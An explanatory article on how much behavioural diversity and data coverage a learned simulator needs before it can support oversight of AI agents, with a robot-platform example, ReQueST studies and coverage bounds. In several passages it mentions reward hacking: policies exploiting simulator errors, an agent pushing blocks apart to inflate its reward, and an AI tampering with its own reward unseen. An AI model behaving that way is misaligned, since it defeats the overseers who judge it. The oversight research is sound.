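# How Much Behavioural Diversity a Learned Simulator Needs Before It Can Support Oversight

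## What a learned simulator is and why its training behaviour matters

A learned simulator is a model trained on records of past interaction to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Researchers also call it a world model or a dynamics model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The modern version owes much to a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside simulations produced by its own model.

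Some systems consult such a model while choosing each action, and others use it to train agents. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, in which a candidate agent is run inside the model and judged on what happens there. This is the use that matters for oversight, which here means judging an agent's behaviour well enough to approve, correct or stop it. The overseer can see a bad outcome in the model before it affects anyone.

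An engineer who builds a simulator from physical equations can state when those equations hold. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned simulator rests instead on assumptions about its training data and how well it generalises from them. Those data cover only what particular agents did, so the simulator has to extrapolate if the agent under review does something else.

### A robot on a platform

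For example, a robot might operate on a platform ten squares long. Every attempt starts on square 1, which has a wall behind it. There is a charging dock on square 5 and a drop past square 10. At each step, the robot can move one square forward, move one square back or stay put. An attempt ends after twelve steps or when the robot falls.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the square the robot stands on. The action is the robot's choice at that moment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transition as one step of the process, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry platform, stepping forward from square 4 leads to square 5 with probability 1. On a slippery one, that probability might be 0.9, with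 a 0.1 chance that the robot stays on square 4. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and it may involve chance. A rollout is the sequence of steps produced by running a policy in the real environment or in a simulator.

The return is the total reward over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. If the robot earns one point for each step that ends on the dock, and we ignore the discount, a robot that walks straight to the dock and stays there scores nine. One that never leaves the wall scores zero. One that walks across the dock and off the edge scores one, so it gets a higher return than the robot that stayed at the wall. A better scoring rule would fix this ranking, but an overseer cares about the fall itself, which an experiment that reports only task scores may not show.

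Real agents rarely see the full state. A robot with a camera observes only part of it and may need its whole history of observations and actions to infer the rest. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore defines the simulator's task as predicting the next observation from the history and the current action.

To train the model, engineers split the records into single steps, each containing a history, an action and the observation that came next. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the recorded observations as probable as possible. The policies that produced the records are called behaviour policies, and they need not be good at the task.

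For the platform, the simplest simulator is a table with thirty cells, one for each pairing of a square and an action. Training fills in cells. An expert robot walks forward from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4, then stays on square 5, so even a thousand expert attempts fill only five cells and leave twenty-five blank. A neural network trained on the same records returns a prediction for all thirty pairings, and its output need not show which five are based on data. Testing on fresh expert records won't expose this problem, because those records fall in the same five cells.

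To run the simulator, the overseer gives it a starting state and lets the policy choose an action. The simulator predicts the next state, the policy chooses another action based on that prediction, and the cycle repeats. The real environment is not involved after the first step.

### Learning from fixed records

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of records, without further interaction with the environment. Researchers in the field mostly care about how well the resulting policy performs, which isn't what an overseer is asking, but work on learned simulators uses the field's datasets and their names throughout. Many of the names come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmark tasks and records.

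| Name | Whose behaviour the records hold | What that would look like on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A fully trained agent | Straight walks to the dock, with squares 6 to 10 absent |
| Medium | One agent whose training stopped early | Walks that overshoot the dock and now and then end in a fall |
| Random | An agent that has learned nothing | Shuffling about near the wall |
| Replay | Successive versions of one agent as it trains | Shuffling at first, then overshoots and falls, then better walks |
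| Play | A person or script pursuing assorted goals | Walks to various squares, some perhaps close to the edge |

The details vary between collections. Fu and colleagues made their medium data for simulated walking robots by stopping an agent's training early and recording a million steps from it. Their "medium-replay" data contain everything the agent did while training to that level. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) still uses the same names, sets medium at roughly a third of the expert's performance, and adds a "full-replay" set that covers training through to the finished agent. Mixtures are also common. "Medium-expert" data are usually half medium and half expert, while *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a blend of 80 percent random and 20 percent expert data.

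"Play" is the loosest label. In D4RL, it covers a four-legged robot walking between hand-picked spots in a maze. In *OGBench*, a newer benchmark (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), it covers a scripted robot arm that repeatedly picks up a random block and puts it somewhere else.

Most of these labels describe how skilled the actor was and don't list the situations the actor got into, which are what matter for a simulator.

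Fu and colleagues also explain that judging a new policy from old records is hard because the new policy favours different actions from the ones in the data, and may take some that the data never include. They avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a trusted, hand-built simulator, so that anyone could run the new policy and see what it did. The overseer of a system with no such simulator has to learn one from old records, which raises the same difficulty.

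### What each simulator would predict

A new agent's policy is to step forward every time. On the real platform, it falls at the tenth step. Three overseers test it, each with a simulator trained on different records.

The first simulator has only expert records. Every forward step in them moved the robot one square, so the simulator may well predict that the robot walks on to squares 11 and 12. Or it may predict that the robot stops at square 5, since every recorded robot did. The records don't separate the effect of the action from the effect of the place, so a simulator can fit them perfectly while ignoring actions. Neither prediction includes a fall, because no fall appeared in training.

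The second overseer has random records. These are better in one respect, because they show all three actions on the squares near the wall, so the simulator can learn what stepping back does. But if the robot picks among its three actions with equal chance, it falls off the edge in only about one attempt in 4,500, so a thousand recorded attempts have roughly a one-in-five chance of including at least one fall. The simulator will probably generalise correctly to squares 6 to 9, where the floor is the same as near the wall, but fail at square 10, where the rule changes.

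The third overseer's records come from partly trained robots, which have learned to go forward but not reliably when to stop. Some of them fell, so this simulator has examples of a forward step from square 10 and can predict the outcome. But if none of those robots ever stepped back from square 10, an agent that walks there and turns round would again be doing something the simulator has no data on.

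Expert data can still be useful, because whether a simulator is adequate depends on the agent it is used to judge. The first simulator is fine for judging another robot that walks to the dock and stays there.

The same problem occurs outside toy examples. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to flights near an expert's path and use it to compute a new controller, which then flies into regions where the model is poor. They also point out that where data are thin, the model can badly underestimate the cost of being there, and optimising a policy inside the model then steers it towards those regions. This is usually called model exploitation, where a policy scores well in the simulator by reaching states where the simulator is wrong. Optimising against a faulty model is enough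 to cause it, even if the agent has no intent to exploit the errors.

A recent case with a physical robot arm looks very much like the first overseer's problem. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulator on successful demonstrations alone, and 90 percent of its predictions for failing actions looked like successes. The figure fell to 33 percent once they added replays of altered actions whose outcomes they had checked by carrying the actions out.

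### Diversity and coverage

More variety in the records could mean more behavioural diversity or better coverage. Behavioural diversity is how much the behaviour policies differ from one another in what they do. Coverage is how well the data include the state-action pairs visited by the target policy, which is the policy of the agent under review.

Suppose the first overseer, worried about relying on one expert robot, collects records from a hundred similar ones with different habits. Some hurry, some pause on square 2, and some back up once before reaching the dock. These records look more varied and fill more of the thirty cells, but at most the fifteen for squares 1 to 5. The gap near the edge is unchanged, and a million more attempts by the same robots wouldn't narrow it. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a dataset can contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes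 of a particular action there, so neither its size nor its visual variety shows whether it covers that action well.

A single policy, however, can fill the gap. If one robot repeatedly walks to a randomly chosen square and takes a random action there, it fills all thirty cells given enough attempts, with no diversity between policies. Park and colleagues built the "navigate" data for their mazes in a similar way, using a noisy expert that repeatedly heads for randomly sampled goals.

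The amount and kind of noise matter, though. The "noisy" data in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* come from an expert that acts at random 20 percent of the time. On the platform, this expert would wander off the dock to square 6 fairly often, but it would usually correct itself. Going from the dock over the edge takes six forward steps that the expert would not choose, and the chance of six such steps in a row is about one in eleven million. Noise added to a competent policy covers states near the ones the policy normally visits. Whether it reaches the hazard depends on how far away the hazard is and how quickly the policy recovers.

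Still, even modest noise can make a large difference. Park and colleagues varied the random noise added to an expert's actions in two robot-arm tasks and trained agents on the results. On the simplest task, moving a single cube, success fell from 99 percent to 6 percent when they removed the noise entirely. They suggest that people collecting such data may need to give coverage much higher priority than skill. The experiment measured how well agents reached their goals and did not test a simulator's predictions, so it supports the point about coverage only indirectly. For a simulator, theorists measure the worst shortfall in coverage with a ratio called the concentrability coefficient.

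### New agents and new environments

A simulator can also fail because the world has changed. If someone waxes the platform or saws off square 10, even a table with all thirty cells correctly filled would become wrong, and no variety of robots on the old platform could have prevented it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this case, where the conditions that generate the data shift, from one where a policy steers into unfamiliar situations. The concern here is a new agent in a known environment.

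*stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing such models, includes an experiment that tests the two changes in turn. It planned with a learned simulator on four sets of 256 trajectories: the expert data used for training, fresh expert data, data from a random policy, and data from a random policy with altered colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. Compared with the second set, the third changes who acted, and the fourth also changes the world. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar settings, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. An overseer may therefore be able to use a rise in error to detect that the simulator is in unfamiliar conditions, but not to identify which particular predictions to distrust.

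### How small errors grow

The discussion so far concerns single predictions. Oversight usually needs a chain of predictions, which can be much less accurate than the individual predictions in it. For example, a simulator might consistently predict that each forward step carries the robot nine tenths of a square. Each prediction looks excellent by itself, but the simulator starts each one from its previous output, so the shortfalls add up. After ten steps, the simulated robot is on square 10 while the real one has gone over the edge.

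In that mild case errors merely accumulate, but in other systems a small difference now makes a large difference later. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) examined this in simulated and physical systems and found that large errors were most strongly linked to systems whose own motion is unstable. For example, a balancing robot is harder to predict far ahead than a parked one. Gaps in the training data make the problem worse. Once a slightly wrong prediction has moved the rollout outside the training data, the simulator has to predict from a state it has no data for, and its next prediction tends to be even less accurate.

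More accurate single steps and shorter rollouts both help, but a short rollout can't show hazards beyond its last step. A five-step rollout from the wall would end with the forward-marching robot on square 6, apparently safe. A real robot can correct a drifting estimate because it gets a fresh observation after every action. An overseer who wants to approve or stop the agent before it moves has no such observations, and must rely on the simulator for every step up to the edge.

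## Deciding which agents and which questions the simulator must handle

Before collecting data, the overseer has to decide which agents the simulator will be used to judge and what it must predict about them, because no set of records is diverse enough for every purpose. Records good enough for checking one robot's next move may be useless for estimating how often a different robot falls.

### Four uses and the coverage each one needs

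The least demanding use is to preview a single action or plan. The overseer knows the starting state and the proposed actions, so the simulator only has to predict their consequences correctly. On the dry platform, the plan "forward four times, then stay" involves only the five square-action pairs that expert records contain. On the slippery platform, the robot may finish its four steps on any square from 1 to 5, so the plan involves nine pairs. An overseer who might intervene also needs to know what the intervention would do. For example, stopping a robot on square 10 helps only if the robot doesn't slide off while staying there.

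Estimating how often an agent fails requires more of the simulator, because it has to be accurate about the agent's rare behaviour. Suppose a robot wanders to square 10 in one attempt out of 20 and falls in one out of ten of those attempts, so that it falls once in 200 attempts overall. If the simulator puts the chance of falling from that square at one in 20, it will estimate one fall in 400 attempts. Running more simulated attempts won't correct the error, because the estimate will converge on one in 400.

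Ranking several agents, as robot developers do with candidate policies, can be easier or harder than this. If robot A falls in 2 percent of attempts and robot B in 6 percent, a simulator that halves both rates still ranks them correctly. But if the records only include A's way of falling, the simulator may miss B's falls, so that B appears safer. The agent whose failures least resemble the recorded ones can therefore rank as the safest. Wang and colleagues add that the evaluator should be sufficiently independent of the agent it evaluates. Independence matters for data too, since a simulator and an agent trained on the same records may have the same gaps.

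People can also judge simulated behaviour, and developers can use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a given situation. For this use, the simulator must produce both behaviour that people would approve of and behaviour they would object to, in enough detail for them to tell the difference. It can be wrong about how likely an agent is to reach a situation, because a person can say that square 10 looks dangerous whether or not the robot would really have reached it.

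The most demanding use is training an agent inside the simulator. If a policy always takes the same action on the same square, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible policies for the platform, and together they use all thirty square-action pairings. An optimiser searches these policies for high scores, which can lead to model exploitation, where a policy scores well because of errors in the simulator.

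Developers can reduce this demand by making the optimiser cautious. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) trained several simulators on the same records and penalised the agent wherever the simulators' predictions disagreed. For an idealised version of the method, they proved that the loss from imperfect predictions depends on how well the data cover the best policy, rather than every policy the optimiser might consider. In a small test environment, performance dropped when they removed the penalty. However, an overseer judging an agent built elsewhere can't use this method, because they don't control the search and so can't keep it close to the data.

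Some systems combine these uses. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tests safety filters that check a robot's proposed actions one at a time and step in if they predict trouble. But the team trained the filters by trial and error inside a learned simulator, so the filters also depend on the simulator correctly predicting the results of the actions tried during training. The simulator's training data included failures as well as successes.

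### What a safety guarantee would require

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of high-stakes AI should provide quantitative guarantees, ideally proofs, that a system meets a written safety requirement. Requirements like "nobody gets hurt" are about outcomes, so such a guarantee needs a world model to predict what the system's outputs will lead to.

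Their world model has to predict what would happen as a result of any given output. It needs enough detail to express the safety requirement, but it doesn't have to describe everything. It should also represent its own uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies, and people should be able to audit it or monitor it in use. It should include all future effects that bear on the requirement and, where feasible, err towards including too many possibilities.

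Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A learned simulator of the kind discussed here is a trained black box, which puts it at Level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires models formally verified against the laws of physics. More diverse data would make a black-box simulator more accurate but wouldn't let anyone audit it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to close some of the gap by having agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that software can verify, though this is still mostly a research programme.

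Dalrymple and colleagues also give a calculation that is useful even without a proof of safety. Suppose a policy is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 95 percent over 50 steps but only 41 percent over 900. The same simulator might therefore be good enough for questions that span a few steps but not for those that span many.

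### ReQueST

The most fully documented case of a learned simulator supporting human oversight is ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) for situations where nobody can write down exactly what counts as unsafe. An agent learning by trial and error would have to do dangerous things to find out, so ReQueST simulates them instead and has a person label them.

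The original version trained its simulator on random behaviour. It then generated four kinds of imagined behaviour for labelling: behaviour the reward model rated highly, behaviour it rated badly, behaviour on which several reward models disagreed, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The highly rated examples let the user catch mistakes in the reward model that an agent would otherwise have learned to exploit. A program stood in for the user and labelled each step good, unsafe or neutral.

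In a two-dimensional navigation task, the resulting reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75 percent of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues had written the movement rule for this task by hand, so the result doesn't show that a learned simulator would have been enough. They did use a learned simulator for a top-down car racing game, and ReQueST beat the comparison methods there too. Performance in that game fell most when they left out the behaviour to which the reward model gave low reward, because the car rarely got into unsafe states unless the method searched for them.

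Random exploration is an awkward choice for a method meant to avoid accidents, since a random policy can have accidents while it collects the data. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures instead. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, then tried the method with data from people. Their agent moved around a three-dimensional arena, seen through its own eyes, and had to eat three apples, one of which was behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In another, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward, and it was unsafe to touch them. The "real" arena was itself a computer game, which allowed the team to count accidents without anyone getting hurt. The procedure had five steps:

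1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, 160 person-hours in all. They produced about 15,000 trajectories, each up to 900 steps or roughly 15 seconds long.
2. The team trained a simulator on these trajectories to predict future camera images from past images and the agent's actions.
3. The simulator generated 500 trajectories from random actions. A contractor drew a "reward sketch" for each clip, a curve showing from moment to moment how well the agent was doing. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it got too close to the edge or a block.
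4. The team trained a reward model on the sketches and used it to find action sequences with very high or very low predicted reward. The contractor sketched 200 of these, and the team retrained the reward model.
5. In the real arena, the agent used the simulator to try out 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each. It took the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then planned again.

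The behavioural diversity came from the instructions in the first step. The team told contractors that their main objective was to explore rather than to eat apples. They were to visit the gate, the middle and the edges, look at things from many angles, and sometimes leave the apples alone. They also had to vary their movement, for example by walking straight for several seconds in one recording and mostly turning in another. Each key press gave an action of fixed size, but the agent could choose any size, so the software randomly varied the size of the contractors' actions. Some contractors still mostly stood idle or walked in a straight line, and the team had to check for this by counting how often their actions changed.

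In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. All the falls during training were contractors' mistakes. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. An agent taking random actions ate one apple and fell in about half of its attempts. In the version with the blocks, the ordinary agent learned to push them apart to give itself a high reward, and only the ReQueST agents could do the task.

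These results show that the simulator was good enough for collecting people's judgements and for planning 100 steps ahead. Rahtz and colleagues hoped to also check a finished agent by running it through whole simulated attempts, but the predictions did not stay coherent for long enough or match the arena closely enough, so even in this case the simulator couldn't be used to estimate an agent's failure rate. They instead chose settings for the reward model according to how well the agent did in the real arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application.

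### Learning about danger from safe records

To test whether the simulator needed the contractors' occasional falls, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state and repeated the rest of the process, with a new simulator, new clips, new sketches and new reward models. The safety of the final agent did not change significantly in either version of the task.

This is encouraging for anyone who can't collect data on accidents, but it isn't evidence that narrow data are enough, because the remaining trajectories still came from people who had been exploring the whole arena, including the areas near the edge. It also helped that the danger was visible in advance. Contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to penalise the approach without the simulator having to predict the fall. The equivalent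 on the platform would be to declare square 10 off limits, so that some records would have to show a robot arriving there but no record of a fall would be needed.

The experiment measured how safely an agent behaved when it planned with the filtered simulator, not whether that simulator could predict a fall. An overseer who wanted to know how often a reckless agent falls would be asking about an event missing from the training data.

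The approach would probably also fail on some tasks. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment its gripper opens, with no dangerous-looking state in between. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that developers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the simulator generalises. An agent might also avoid the problem by sticking closely to behaviour that people have approved, such as carrying the cup with its gripper closed. This wouldn't have worked with the red blocks, though, because they were on the way to the apples.

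A helicopter responds differently in aerobatic manoeuvres than in cautious flight, so no amount of cautious exploration would capture the dynamics needed to simulate aerobatics. The records would have to include the manoeuvres, which few people can fly. Better records wouldn't help if an AI system tampered with its own reward in a way that people couldn't recognise, because people would mislabel even an accurate simulation of it.

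Rahtz and colleagues also tested how much data the simulator needed, using up to 100,000 trajectories. Prediction error fell smoothly as the amount increased, with no threshold below which the simulator stopped working. These trajectories all came from random actions, so the test shows the effect of more data but not of a more varied mix. Even with the largest dataset, some apples flickered in and out of view, which the team attributed mainly to the model's design. The reward model needed far less data, and the agent stopped improving after about 250 sketches.

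### Later versions

Several groups have since changed how people give feedback. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced labels for individual states with choices between two imagined trajectories. They also gave the data-collecting agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, since random actions may not explore enough.

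Pace and colleagues studied settings such as medicine, where nobody can explore and the simulator must be learned from existing records. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, their method needed about 225 comparisons between imagined trajectories to reach a given level of performance, compared with about 642 when the trajectories came directly from the records. They also varied the quality of the behaviour policy in a small test environment. Near-optimal data worked best, but fully optimal data had so little variety that it was hard to learn people's preferences from it. These experiments aimed to find one good policy, and an overseer who has to recognise bad policies could need quite different data.

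The closest successor to ReQueST is *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026). In this work, a person played inside the simulator and got into trouble on purpose, so the computer didn't have to search for informative behaviour. In the car racing game, this took five minutes of play, compared with about four hours of waiting for the best ReQueST model. The clips were also more varied, scoring 25.64 on a measure of diversity against 14.38 for ReQueST.

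However, showing people more varied clips did not make the car safer. The agent's score improved somewhat (p = 0.06), but it spent about as much time on the grass as before. Asking people whether each clip was safe before asking which one they preferred did reduce the time on the grass. Most of the feedback came from one person, so it is unclear how general this result is, but it suggests that people still need to be asked about safety even when they see varied clips.

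Kazantzidis and colleagues trained their simulator on 600 mostly safe trajectories, with some deliberate mistakes. They recommend including past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier. This recommendation conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Rahtz and colleagues. For a hazard like a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues count being close to the edge as the unsafe state, and the filtered records in the Rahtz experiment could still include that state.

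They also found that the car drove surprisingly well when the simulator was trained on only 25 trajectories and could barely reproduce a turn, though it failed when the simulator was trained on ten. The car kept replanning from new images as it drove. An overseer judging it in advance would not have those images, so good driving with a poor simulator is weak evidence that the simulator can support oversight.

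### A specification for the platform

Wang and colleagues recommend that any strong safety claim state its operating domain, assumptions, time horizon and remaining failure modes. An overseer can write most of this down before collecting data. For the slippery platform, it might look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Agents | Three candidate robots and any retrained versions of them, all starting on square 1 |
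| Main question | In what share of attempts does the robot reach square 10? |
| Decision | Approve a robot if the predicted share is below 5 percent |
| Horizon | A full attempt of 12 steps, with no fresh observations along the way |
| Tolerable error | The predicted share is within 5 percentage points of the true one for every robot |
| Ranking | Only if two robots' predicted shares differ by more than 10 points |
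| Not covered | A newly waxed or shortened platform, other starting squares, more than one robot at a time |

The overseer can ask whether a robot will go to square 10 instead of whether it will fall, an idea taken from the safe-data experiment. The simulator then doesn't need to predict what happens on square 10, so it must handle only 27 of the 30 pairings, and nobody has to record a fall. However, the overseer will reject some robots that would have gone to square 10 and turned back safely.

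The records need to cover all 27 pairings because the overseer must also judge "any retrained versions" of the robots, and a retrained robot might use any pairing. If the overseer only had to judge the three current robots, the records could leave out any pairing that none of them uses.

The tolerable error also determines how much data the overseer needs. By the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, keeping the error within 5 points over 12 steps allows about a one in 235 chance of error at each step. If the true chance of slipping is 0.1, estimating it that closely takes about 5,000 records of a single pairing. Tightening the tolerance to one point would raise this to about 130,000. These figures are cautious because they assume that every error pushes the result in the same direction. The per-step limit also has to hold for the steps that the robots under review take, not just for those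 in the expert records.

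## Calculating how well a mix of policies covers a new agent

Before a new robot has run, an overseer can measure the simulator's average error on records of other robots, but not its error on the steps the new robot will take. The theory of coverage relates these two errors and lets the overseer compare possible mixes of data before collecting any.

### Occupancy and the concentrability coefficient

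A policy's occupancy, d(s, a), is the share of its steps in which it is in state s and takes action a. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines occupancy separately for each step of an attempt, and averaging over the steps gives this share. If μ(s, a) is the share of the records that contain the same pair, the concentrability coefficient C is the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all the pairs the target policy visits.

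C is 1 when the data match the target's behaviour exactly. It can't be lower, because both sets of shares add up to one. If the target visits even one pair that the data lack, C is infinite.

The robot that always steps forward on the dry platform takes one forward step from each of the ten squares. Expert records cover the first four of these steps with a ratio of 1 but contain no forward step from square 5, so C is infinite. A random robot steps forward from square 10 in about one attempt in 4,500, so C is about 4,500 for random records. If the overseer only asks whether the robot will reach square 10, the last step that matters is the one from square 9. Random robots take that step in about one attempt in 800, so C falls to about 800. Better data lower C more than an easier question does. A robot that walks to a randomly chosen square and then acts at random will step forward from square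 10 in at least one attempt in 30, so C is at most 30 even for predicting the fall.

### From single-step errors to a wrong prediction

The simulation lemma relates one-step errors to errors over a whole rollout. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration (Lobel and Parr, 2024, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*). The version for oversight concerns the probability that an event, such as a fall, occurs within H steps.

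Let ε(s, a) be the simulator's one-step error, meaning the largest gap between the real and predicted probability of any set of next states. For example, if the real chance of slipping is 0.10 and the simulator puts it at 0.12, the error is 0.02. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Imagine a rollout that uses the real environment for its first k steps and the simulator for the rest. With k = 0 it is entirely simulated, and with k = H it is entirely real.
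2. Raising k by one replaces a single simulated step with a real one. That step starts from a state the target policy reached in the real environment, and the simulator still produces everything after it.
3. From each possible next state, the event has some probability between 0 and 1. The replacement changes the distribution of next states by at most ε(s, a), so it changes the probability of the event by at most the average of ε(s, a) over the places where the target might be at that step.
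4. Getting from k = 0 to k = H takes H replacements. The total change is therefore at most the sum of the one-step errors along the target's path, which is H times the average of ε under the target's occupancy.
5. No pair is more than C times as common in the target's behaviour as in the data. The average error under the target's occupancy is therefore at most C times the average error on the data.

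Putting these together gives:

error in the predicted probability ≤ H × C × average one-step error on the data

Suppose an attempt lasts 20 steps, C is 10 and the average one-step error on the data is 0.001. The predicted probability of failure could then be wrong by 0.2, so the real failure rate could be 23 percent when the predicted rate is 3 percent. To guarantee that the predicted probability is wrong by at most 0.01, the overseer would need an average one-step error of 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If the data matched the target exactly, an average one-step error of one in 2,000 would be enough.

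*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same kind of bound, with a limit on the error at every step, to choose between candidate actions. If the best candidate leads the others by more than twice the error limit, the simulator will pick it. The platform's specification sets the ranking threshold at twice the tolerable error for the same reason.

Most published versions of the lemma are about an agent's return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error in the return grows with the square of the horizon, because the chance of being in the wrong state grows with each step and affects every later reward. For the probability of a single event, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, so it is easier to predict reliably whether the agent ever falls than how much reward it collects.

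Lobel and Parr show that adding up errors in this way overstates the damage when errors are large or rollouts are long. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions overlap. If the one-step error is at most ε in every state, the overlap after n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same expression that Dalrymple and colleagues use. With a one-step error of 0.001 over 900 steps, adding up the errors gives a possible error of up to 90 percent, while the overlap bound limits it to 59 percent. Lobel and Parr prove that their corresponding bound on the return can't be improved, using an example in which the real agent stays in a rewarding state forever and the simulated one has a small chance of leaving it at each step.

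However, this saving depends on a limit on the error that holds in every state, so an overseer who knows only the average error can't rely on it. The simulator might be badly wrong at step 3 in some rollouts and at step 8 in others, and those errors would add up in full because they affect different rollouts.

### What each policy's share contributes

If a policy supplied a share s of the records, C for that policy is at most 1/s. Each pair's frequency in the data is at least s times its frequency under the policy, because the policy's own records contribute that much and records from other policies can only add to it. A robot that supplied a tenth of the data therefore has a C of at most 10, the figure in the calculation above.

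Under this rule, C stays fairly low even when the mix includes many policies. With 20 policies in equal shares, C is at most 20 for each of them. If one source of data gives C = 30 alone and makes up half of the mix, C is at most 60.

These ratios concern shares of a dataset, so they apply most directly when the overseer has a fixed budget. Adding a million expert records to an existing set of random ones raises C for a robot that only the random records cover, even though the useful records are all still there. The average error on the data may also fall, because the new records are easy to predict, so an overseer who watched only C or only the average error would be misled.

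The rule also assumes that the target policy contributed to the data, which a held-out agent by definition did not. A held-out agent may still resemble one that did, but small differences at each step can compound into large ones. Suppose that in every state, a retrained robot is at most 1.1 times as likely to take any given action as the old version was. Over 20 steps, it is at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely to follow a particular path. If the old version supplied a tenth of the data, C for the retrained robot is at most 67. With a factor of 1.5 at each step, the limit on C would be over 33,000.

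Combining recorded behaviours doesn't guarantee coverage. An agent might follow one recorded policy for ten steps and then switch to another. If the records contain no such switch, the agent may reach states that don't appear in them.

### A tree of choices

An artificial environment lets us compare data mixes exactly. The environment is a branching tree in which every step has two possible actions and no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. An expert always takes the same path through the tree. The target agent follows the expert's path for ten steps and takes the other action on the eleventh.

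Expert data contain no record of the eleventh step, so C is infinite. A random policy makes the same eleven choices with probability 1/2¹¹, so C at that point is 2,048. An equal mix of expert and random data doubles this to 4,096, because the expert half contributes nothing there. If the expert instead makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, it follows the right path for ten steps and then errs with probability 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.03, so C is about 33.

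In practical terms, 100 records of the deviation would take about 3,300 attempts by the noisy expert or about 205,000 by the random policy.

The advantage depends on how often the target deviates from the expert. The next table gives C for a target that takes 20 steps and deviates on some of them.

| Deviations | Noisy expert only | Random only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1,048,576 | 5.6 |
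| 1 | 53 | 1,048,576 | 106 |
| 2 | about 1,000 | 1,048,576 | about 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,000 | 1,048,576 | about 38,000 |
| 4 | about 364,000 | 1,048,576 | about 540,000 |
| 5 | about 6.9 million | 1,048,576 | about 1.8 million |

The noisy expert does better than random data for up to four deviations and worse for five or more. The half-and-half mix is never more than twice as bad as the better of its two components, while the wrong component alone can be thousands of times worse. An overseer who doesn't know how much a new agent will deviate therefore has a good reason to mix levels of noise.

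Still, many of these numbers are too large to be practical. With C at 19,000, keeping the error over 20 steps below 0.01 would require an average one-step error of about one in 38 million. In a true tree, no dataset of practical size covers agents that deviate often.

### When different paths lead to the same state

In most environments, unlike in a tree, different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. For example, a robot that steps back twice may end up on the same square as one that pauses twice, and a record of either helps to predict what happens next from that square.

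Suppose the state in the artificial environment depends only on the last three actions. There are then eight states and 16 state-action pairs. After the first three steps, random data contain each pair equally often, so C never exceeds 16, however often the target deviates. The noisy expert gives a C of about 23 for a target that deviates once. Random data are now better even for one deviation, because a random policy's early mistakes no longer affect which states it reaches later.

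Xie and colleagues measure this property of an environment with a number they call coverability. It is the lowest C that any data distribution could achieve for every policy in a given class at once, even a distribution designed with perfect knowledge of the environment. They prove that coverability also equals the largest value, over all steps, of a sum across state-action pairs. Each term in the sum is the highest probability with which any policy in the class can reach that pair at that step.

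For each branch of the tree, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the total at step 20 is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Random data achieve exactly this total, so no other dataset could do better for all policies together. On the platform, the total is 30, one for each square-action pair.

Low coverability only means that good data could exist. The platform's coverability is 30, but random records give C of about 4,500 for the forward-marching robot because a robot acting at random rarely gets far from the wall. Someone has to find policies that produce the right distribution. Doing this before knowing the task or agent is called reward-free exploration.

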